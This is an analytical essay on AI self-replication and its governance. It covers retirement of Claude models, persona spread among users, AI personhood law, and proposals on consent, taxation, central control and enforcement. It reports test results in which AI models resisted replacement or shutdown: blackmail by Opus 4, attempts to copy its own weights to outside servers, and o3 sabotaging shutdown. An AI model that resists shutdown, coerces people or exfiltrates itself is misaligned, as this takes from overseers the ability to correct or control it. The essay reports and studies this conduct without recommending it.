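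Anthropic gave several reasons for its promise to keep the weights of retired models. Some of its models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, users miss particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and the models might have interests that matter morally. Keeping the weights costs little and creates no running copies, but it makes retirement reversible.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which had a devoted following. After retiring the model in January 2026, the company kept it available to paying users. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, and Anthropic gave it an online newsletter. The model's stated preference therefore affected what its copies were used for. But Opus 3 did not choose to be interviewed, and a less popular model might have received less. The staff who made the decision were also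 fond of it, so it is hard to say how much its preference mattered.

### Models' statements about retirement and copying

Developers have started to publish evidence about such preferences in system cards, which describe how a model was tested before release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reports an experiment in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It learned from emails that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers designed the situation to leave it few other ways to avoid replacement. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of trials, even when the emails stated that its replacement was more capable and shared its values.

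A model that cared only about its values would have had less reason to object to such a successor, so the behaviour looks more like self-preservation, though the model could also have been continuing a familiar story about blackmail. In a follow-up study, Anthropic researchers asked Opus 4 to state whether it thought the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55 percent of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real, but in under 7 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. A model that was playing along with an obvious fiction should have shown the opposite pattern.

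Blackmail of this kind is an attempt to stay in use and would produce no extra copies. The same system card describes a few cases in which Opus 4 tried to copy its files to an outside server. These generally occurred when the researchers had told the model that it was about to be retrained for extremely harmful purposes and had given it an apparently safe place to send the files. In those cases, copying was a way to protect its values. The researchers found that starting an escape this way was much rarer and harder to produce than a willingness to continue one that the model believed had already begun.

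Models have made milder statements in calmer interviews. Eleos AI Research, a group that studies whether AI systems have welfare, interviewed Opus 4 before its release and found it highly suggestible. The model spoke as if it had feelings when the interviewer assumed that it did, and expressed uncertainty otherwise. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its coming retirement, but asked Anthropic to give more support to users attached to particular models. Claude Opus 4.6, interviewed for its February 2026 system card, raised its lack of memory between conversations as a concern. These statements are about continuity or users, and none is a request for more copies.

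Such statements are weak evidence that a model does or doesn't want to replicate. Models may be imitating human writing, as Drexler suggested, and developers also train them in how to discuss these subjects. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, in which it addresses retirement and tells the model not to copy itself out of the company's control. If Claude later speaks calmly to an interviewer about being retired, that may be a result of this training. Developers will also find it easier to release a model that seems content, so reassuring answers could become more common over several generations of models, whether or not they are accurate.

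The questions are also ambiguous. "Do you want to continue?" could refer to one conversation, to the files or to a character that several models share. A person has only one life to think about, but a model might reasonably answer yes for the character and no for the conversation.

Interview answers also require no sacrifice from a model, unlike spending its earnings on copies that don't help with its work. In its welfare assessment of Opus 4, Anthropic used interviews but also offered the model pairs of tasks and recorded which one it picked. The model mostly avoided harmful tasks. The same method could test whether a model picks a better result on a task or an extra copy of itself that doesn't help with the task.

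### Personas that users repost

Users can also spread a character without copying any model files. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected cases of people who came to believe that a chatbot had awakened as a distinct being. Most cases involved GPT-4o and began in the spring of 2025. The personas talked about similar subjects, including spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, and many encouraged their users to post about them. Some users shared prompts, called seeds, meant to awaken a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others posted texts meant to preserve a persona so that someone could revive it later.

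Such a persona meets Lewontin's conditions. Its prompts vary, some are reposted more than others, and each produces a character resembling the one that helped write it. Suppose 2,000 people read each posted prompt and one in 1,000 of them tries it. If 40 percent of those who try it post their own version, each prompt leads to an average of 0.8 new ones, and 100 prompts shrink to about 11 after ten rounds. If 60 percent do, each leads to 1.2, and 100 prompts grow to about 620. A persona that becomes slightly better at persuading people to repost can therefore spread instead of dying out.

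Lopez calls the personas parasitic because of their effects on users, and doesn't assume that they intend to spread. People who repost a seed usually do so because the persona has made them feel understood or given them a mission. A persona that pleases people and one that pushes for its own spread can therefore lead to the same pattern of posts, and the second kind may even succeed by pleasing users.

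A spreading persona also adds fewer running copies than the posts might suggest. Most people who try a seed already use a chatbot, so the seed mainly changes the character of copies that would have run anyway. The total rises only if users chat for longer or subscribe. The provider still controls the underlying model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users who wanted to keep a persona had to try recreating it on another model.

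An experiment could partly separate the two explanations. Researchers could remove every line that encourages reposting from a set of seeds, then give the original and edited versions to different volunteers. If both versions spread equally well, pleasing users would be enough to explain the spread. If only the originals spread, the spread would depend on the encouragement to repost, but the researchers would still have to find out whether the model wrote those lines because it wanted copies or because earlier users had liked them.

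## Law and proposals on who may copy a mind

Under present law a digital mind is software, so the ordinary rules about copying files determine who may copy one. A company that keeps its model private relies mainly on trade-secret law, which protects valuable information as long as the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Copyright covers the code programmers write to run a model. It may not cover the model's parameters, because training produces them automatically and an American appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that copyright requires a human author. Contracts provide some of the missing protection, since customers agree to use the model only through the company's interface and employees promise not to take the files.

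When a developer publishes a model's files, the licence determines what other people may do with them. Many open-weight models come with a licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them. Meta's Llama licences are stricter and require separate permission for companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out.

These rules protect developers from other people, and a model's consent doesn't affect whether copying it is legal. A model also couldn't break the rules by copying itself, because it isn't a legal person, so a court would have to find a human or a company to hold responsible.

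### Why an AI system cannot own itself

The vast majority of legal systems recognise only two kinds of person, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026): human beings, and bodies such as companies to which the law gives certain rights and duties. A state could add AI systems to the second kind. For now, *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains, the law generally treats them as tools, products or services, which cannot own or transfer assets. For example, the law professor Peter Salib said in *44* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, that if OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emptied the digital wallet of a future GPT-6, he would break no law, because the coins would already be his.

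Newer property law has not changed this. England's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses, confirms that a thing can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim such as a debt. The Act may help people own digital assets, but it gives those assets no rights.

Four American states have banned AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, and counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022. Idaho's law predates ChatGPT, and public debate about it mostly concerned environmentalism and animal rights. Tennessee's governor signed the newest of the four laws in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Other states may follow. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient,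 and a Kentucky legislator announced a bill in September (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

AI systems already had no rights in these states, so the bans mainly stop judges from recognising any. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that none of the bans has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. It also reports a court challenge to Utah's law.

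The bans leave owners to decide whether to copy an AI, but don't settle who the owner is. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would define an AI system's owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates it. For an open-weight model, that could include both the original developer and someone running a copy at home, though only the person running that copy can switch it off.

### Consent is not enough

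Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that governments regulate the reproduction of digital minds. They warn that without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run would override the values of existing governments and voters. They also think profit-seeking firms and states may lack a parent's concern for the minds they create.

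If a mind can give informed consent, they would forbid anyone to put it to work without that consent. But they do not think consent reliably protects even a mind as capable as a human adult. A developer could engineer the consent, or buyers' demand for compliance could lead one unusually compliant mind to copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

Suppose 999 of 1,000 minds refuse to work without days off, and one agrees. If its copies fill a million jobs, about 99.9 percent of all digital minds will have consented to work without days off, and nobody will have broken the law. A consent rule protects the minds that refuse, but a mind that agrees, like Hanson's willing lawyer, can still supply as many copies as buyers want.

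*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* raises the deeper objection that developers choose what a digital mind will want, and therefore what it will consent to, whereas people object to servitude because evolution gave them needs of their own. In its hypothetical example, a political campaign trains AI systems to argue with voters online. The systems keep posting after the election, and being silenced might feel to them like suffocation. The problem is that the campaign, without forcing them to do anything, created minds that want to do something nobody else wants done. A developer could create a wish to replicate in the same way.

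Bostrom and Shulman partly anticipate this, saying that we should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum design standards, such as requiring that sentient digital minds be able to refuse tasks for good reasons and to say that they want to leave. These standards would still allow a mind that can refuse but almost never wants to.

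### Votes, welfare and theft

An owner may want copies for political power instead of work. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

The votes could be very cheap. In the earlier example of the lawyer, a copy costs $1,000 a year to run, or less than $3 a day. If every mind running on election day could vote, a million votes would cost about $2.7 million. Requiring voters to have run for a year would raise the price to $1 billion, which a rich owner might still pay. The copies would not need jobs, so wages would not limit their number, and selection would favour loyalty over skill. A mind with strong political views could do the same with its own money, even if it did not want to replicate for its own sake.

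AI Frontiers suggests that legislators who fear this could ban AI voting without denying AIs every kind of legal status. Legislators could also divide a mind's vote among its copies, so that copying didn't increase its voting power, but that would reward owners who started new lineages or altered copies enough to pass them off as new. Officials would also have to decide how many voters there were. *Artificial Persons* (2026) doubts that this question has a clear answer for a system that can copy itself at will and then merge with the copies.

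Welfare payments raise a similar problem. Suppose a government pays every mind $1,500 a year and a copy costs $1,000 a year to run. Each idle copy then yields a $500 profit. If a population of one million digital minds doubled every three months, the yearly bill would rise from $1.5 billion to about $1.5 trillion in two and a half years. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run, though the problem would take far longer to appear with humans.

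Such payments would remove the main obstacle for a mind that wants copies but cannot afford them. An owner who could collect the payments would have just as strong a reason to make copies, so a government would need to limit copying by both.

Bostrom and Shulman also argue that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. Under present law, the victim of such a theft is the company that loses its secret. If the stolen file is a mind, the copy that runs on the thief's computer is also a victim, and the mind's other copies may lose their livelihoods because the thief can now sell the skills they depend on. But a mind that wanted to replicate might help the thief. The police would then be looking for a runaway that might strongly object to being returned to its owner.

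### Allow copying and tax it

Hanson advised governments in 1994 to allow the copying of emulations. He expected copying to raise total wealth, so that in principle almost everyone could gain. He argued that a ban would move copying abroad or into hiding, perhaps behind encryption. Delay would let hardware get cheaper, which he thought would give the first emulations a bigger head start and make the eventual outcome less equal.

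If voters insisted on action, Hanson preferred to tax emulations and copies and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. He admitted that governments often fail to identify those people. If each copy is counted separately, the tax would also take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

A tax limits copying whether owners or minds make the decision. In the lawyer example, the $150 tax left competing owners with about 7,600 copies. Under the same tax, the self-owned mind that values each copy at $200 would make about 11,100 copies instead of 15,625. That mind would still make more copies than the owners, because the tax raises everyone's costs equally.

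Hanson warned against especially heavy taxes and against treating emulations as property. He argued that societies contain many groups that could seize power if they coordinated, but that violence is more common between groups that live apart. He concluded that emulations should work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else.

In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson still wants the economy to be free to create digital minds whenever that is profitable, and the minds to be free to choose their jobs and ways of life. He writes that keeping them servile "looks a lot like slavery to me". He now has another reason to want them to multiply. He believes that the dominant human culture is drifting into dysfunction and that strong selection among digital minds could restart healthy cultural evolution, so he opposes strong limits on reproduction.

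This freedom begins only once a mind exists, and profit determines which minds are created. One reader of the post asked whether it would be slavery to let somebody clean houses for almost no pay if they wanted nothing more. The reader thought not, but was less sure that it would be ethical to create such a person knowingly. Under Hanson's policy, that cleaner would be free to leave, but whoever made a million cleaners with no wish to leave would also profit.

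### Central control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central human control of AI reproduction because they fear the selection that Hanson welcomes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes the control they want as "absolute and complete".

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, described how people might control the reproduction of physical robots that evolve. A single centre would build every new robot, limit how many it made each day and test each one before release. It would also have a switch to stop all reproduction. If robots learned to build offspring elsewhere, people could restrict the supply of an essential ingredient. Each robot could also carry a recorder like an aeroplane's, in case it stopped reporting what it did.

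Digital minds would need computer chips, which would be hard to control because millions of people already own chips that can run at least a small model. A central authority could more easily control the large data centres that the most capable models need.

Central control of copying would restrain a mind that wanted to multiply, but it would restrain owner demand only if the authority also refused owners' requests. A daily limit on copies would not help the copies that owners received. The authority would also be well placed to mass-produce loyal voters or soldiers. Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to supervise AI security forces jointly, and the same precaution would make sense for a reproduction centre.

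### Property and contracts for minds

To protect humans, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems some of the rights that companies have, namely to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them. They argue that under present law, an owner who finds that a system has goals of its own will switch it off or retrain it, so the system has reason to escape or attack first. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it. A system that could trade and keep its earnings would lose all its future income by starting a conflict. Salib told Filan that their model was very simple, with only two players who care about the distant future as much as the present. The model also does not apply to a system so powerful that it could win with little loss to itself.

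These rights would return part of the copying decision to the mind. Salib accepted that a company would no longer have full control over when such a system runs and what work it does. The system could also spend its earnings on more computing power. But the right to own money would not give it ownership of its own files. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes adding that right by making an AI system the permanent legal owner of its parameters and of the computing power it needs to exist.

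Ownership of a mind's parameters is complicated when a million copies share them. If any copy could authorise more, a buyer would need to persuade only the most compliant one, but if all had to agree, a single copy could block the rest. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict individual copies' right to sell the valuable intellectual property they contain, since otherwise nobody would pay to train the original.

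Salib expects that if a law granted these rights without paying developers, companies would stop making such systems or move abroad. He suggests that each system could owe its maker a share of its revenue, perhaps 15 or 20 percent, up to a fixed total. In the lawyer example, with a 20 percent share, a copy would have to earn $1,250 to cover its $1,000 cost, and the number of copies would fall from 10,000 to 6,400. It could return to 10,000 once the debt was paid off.

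The developer would keep the earlier, and perhaps more important, power to shape the system's preferences. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Goldstein and Salib object that an owner can now delete a system that refuses to work and train a more compliant one. Yet Salib agreed with Filan that developers could continue to shape a system's behaviour during its initial training. The system would then make its own decisions about copying, but based on preferences its developer had chosen.

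*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a compromise called the A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. An AI manager holds a digital key that lets it spend the company's money and sign contracts. The manager can start as many copies as the budget allows and give each one limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. A company that wastes its money can no longer pay for computing power, so managers that buy useless copies should disappear, as Hanson predicted for minds that copy indiscriminately.

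A digital manager that wants customers to get help would welcome an exact copy, which would work toward the same goal. But one that wants to help them itself might not want a copy with equal powers, because the copy would compete with it for the company's money.

According to AI Frontiers, current bans on AI personhood do not specify whether AI systems may run a company. Some newer bills would bar them from corporate office, and Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, already requires directors to be human.

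### Opposite dangers

Each arrangement treats a mind that wants to multiply differently from one that will agree to anything.

| Who decides | A mind that wants to multiply | A mind that agrees to anything |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner | Gets only the copies its owner wants | Its owner can copy it without limit |
| A central authority | Gets only the copies the authority allows | Depends on how the authority treats it |
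| An AI manager in an A-corp | Can make copies until the money runs out | Can be copied whenever the manager finds it useful |
| The mind itself | Can make every copy it can pay for | Nobody can force it, but anyone can ask |

If owners control copying, they can restrain a mind that wants to replicate, but a compliant mind has no protection against being copied. If minds own themselves, those that want to replicate are free to do so, and compliant minds are only partly protected because they will still agree to be copied even though they no longer have to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports some rights for digital minds but warns that others could make it easier for them to take over. A right to refuse being copied seems much safer in this respect than a right to make copies, and a legislature could grant the first without the second. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*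 (2025) notes that if AI systems were legal persons in the way companies are, lawmakers could choose which rights to give them.

### Quotas and a duty of upkeep

Other rules would limit both owners and minds. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines 627 clauses that AI agents drafted for a law of their own. One clause would let an agent use at most 2 percent of its computing power each day to replicate itself. Anything beyond routine maintenance would need approval from 70 percent of the "resource-stewards" among the agents.

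A limit of two percent a day still allows fast growth. Suppose creating a copy takes one day's computing power, which the parent needs 50 days to set aside, and each copy then receives its own allowance. The population could double every 50 days and grow 128-fold in a year. The need for approval would slow this growth, unless most of the stewards were copies of the agent asking. A limit on the total would be firmer, but an owner could get round a limit on the number of copies by running each one faster, and inspectors would find chips easier to count than minds.

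A duty of upkeep would require whoever makes a copy to pay to keep it running. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI persons would have a right to go on existing. It says this might include a right to the necessary energy, but does not firmly endorse that. If a copy costs $1,000 a year to run and savings earn 5 percent a year, its maker would have to set aside $20,000 to run it indefinitely.

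An owner who planned to run the copy forever would lose little, because the fund would cover costs the owner would have to pay anyway. The duty would be most burdensome for short-lived copies. An AI system that wanted fifty helpers for an afternoon would need $1 million. The duty would also slow down a mind eager to copy itself. The $62.5 million that could cover the yearly losses on 15,625 copies in the earlier example would fund only 3,125 copies at the start.

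Requiring only that owners keep each mind's files would be much cheaper and might remove one reason for a mind to copy itself. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. Models that resisted did so more often when told in the prompt that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. If they were trying to survive, a guaranteed backup might make them resist less, though the longer prompt may just have made shutdown seem more important.

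### Finding and punishing illegal copies

Enforcing any of these limits requires finding the copies. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry of AI agents, under which banks and other firms would refuse to deal with unregistered ones. This could work well against a copy that needs customers and a bank account, but it would not stop someone from running an open-weight model on hardware outside the system. A program like EternalSeedBox, which pays for its servers in Bitcoin, also doesn't need a bank.

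Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that searches a computer, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memory of everything else. Its code could be public so anyone could check how it worked. Somebody would still have to make sure the inspector searched every computer, including those in countries that had not agreed to inspections.

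Punishment is difficult too, because deleting one copy does little harm to a lineage with thousands more. Hanson suggested that the law could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them did, with fines where possible, and let families of copies insure themselves. That might deter copies that care about each other, but would be unfair to a copy that had separated from the others years before. Arbel and colleagues would fine the A-corp, because its managers need its money whatever their goals are. Its human owners would normally lose only what they had invested, so they might put very little into a company that made illegal copies. Courts can already make owners pay more when a company has too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues want them to do so readily for A-corps.
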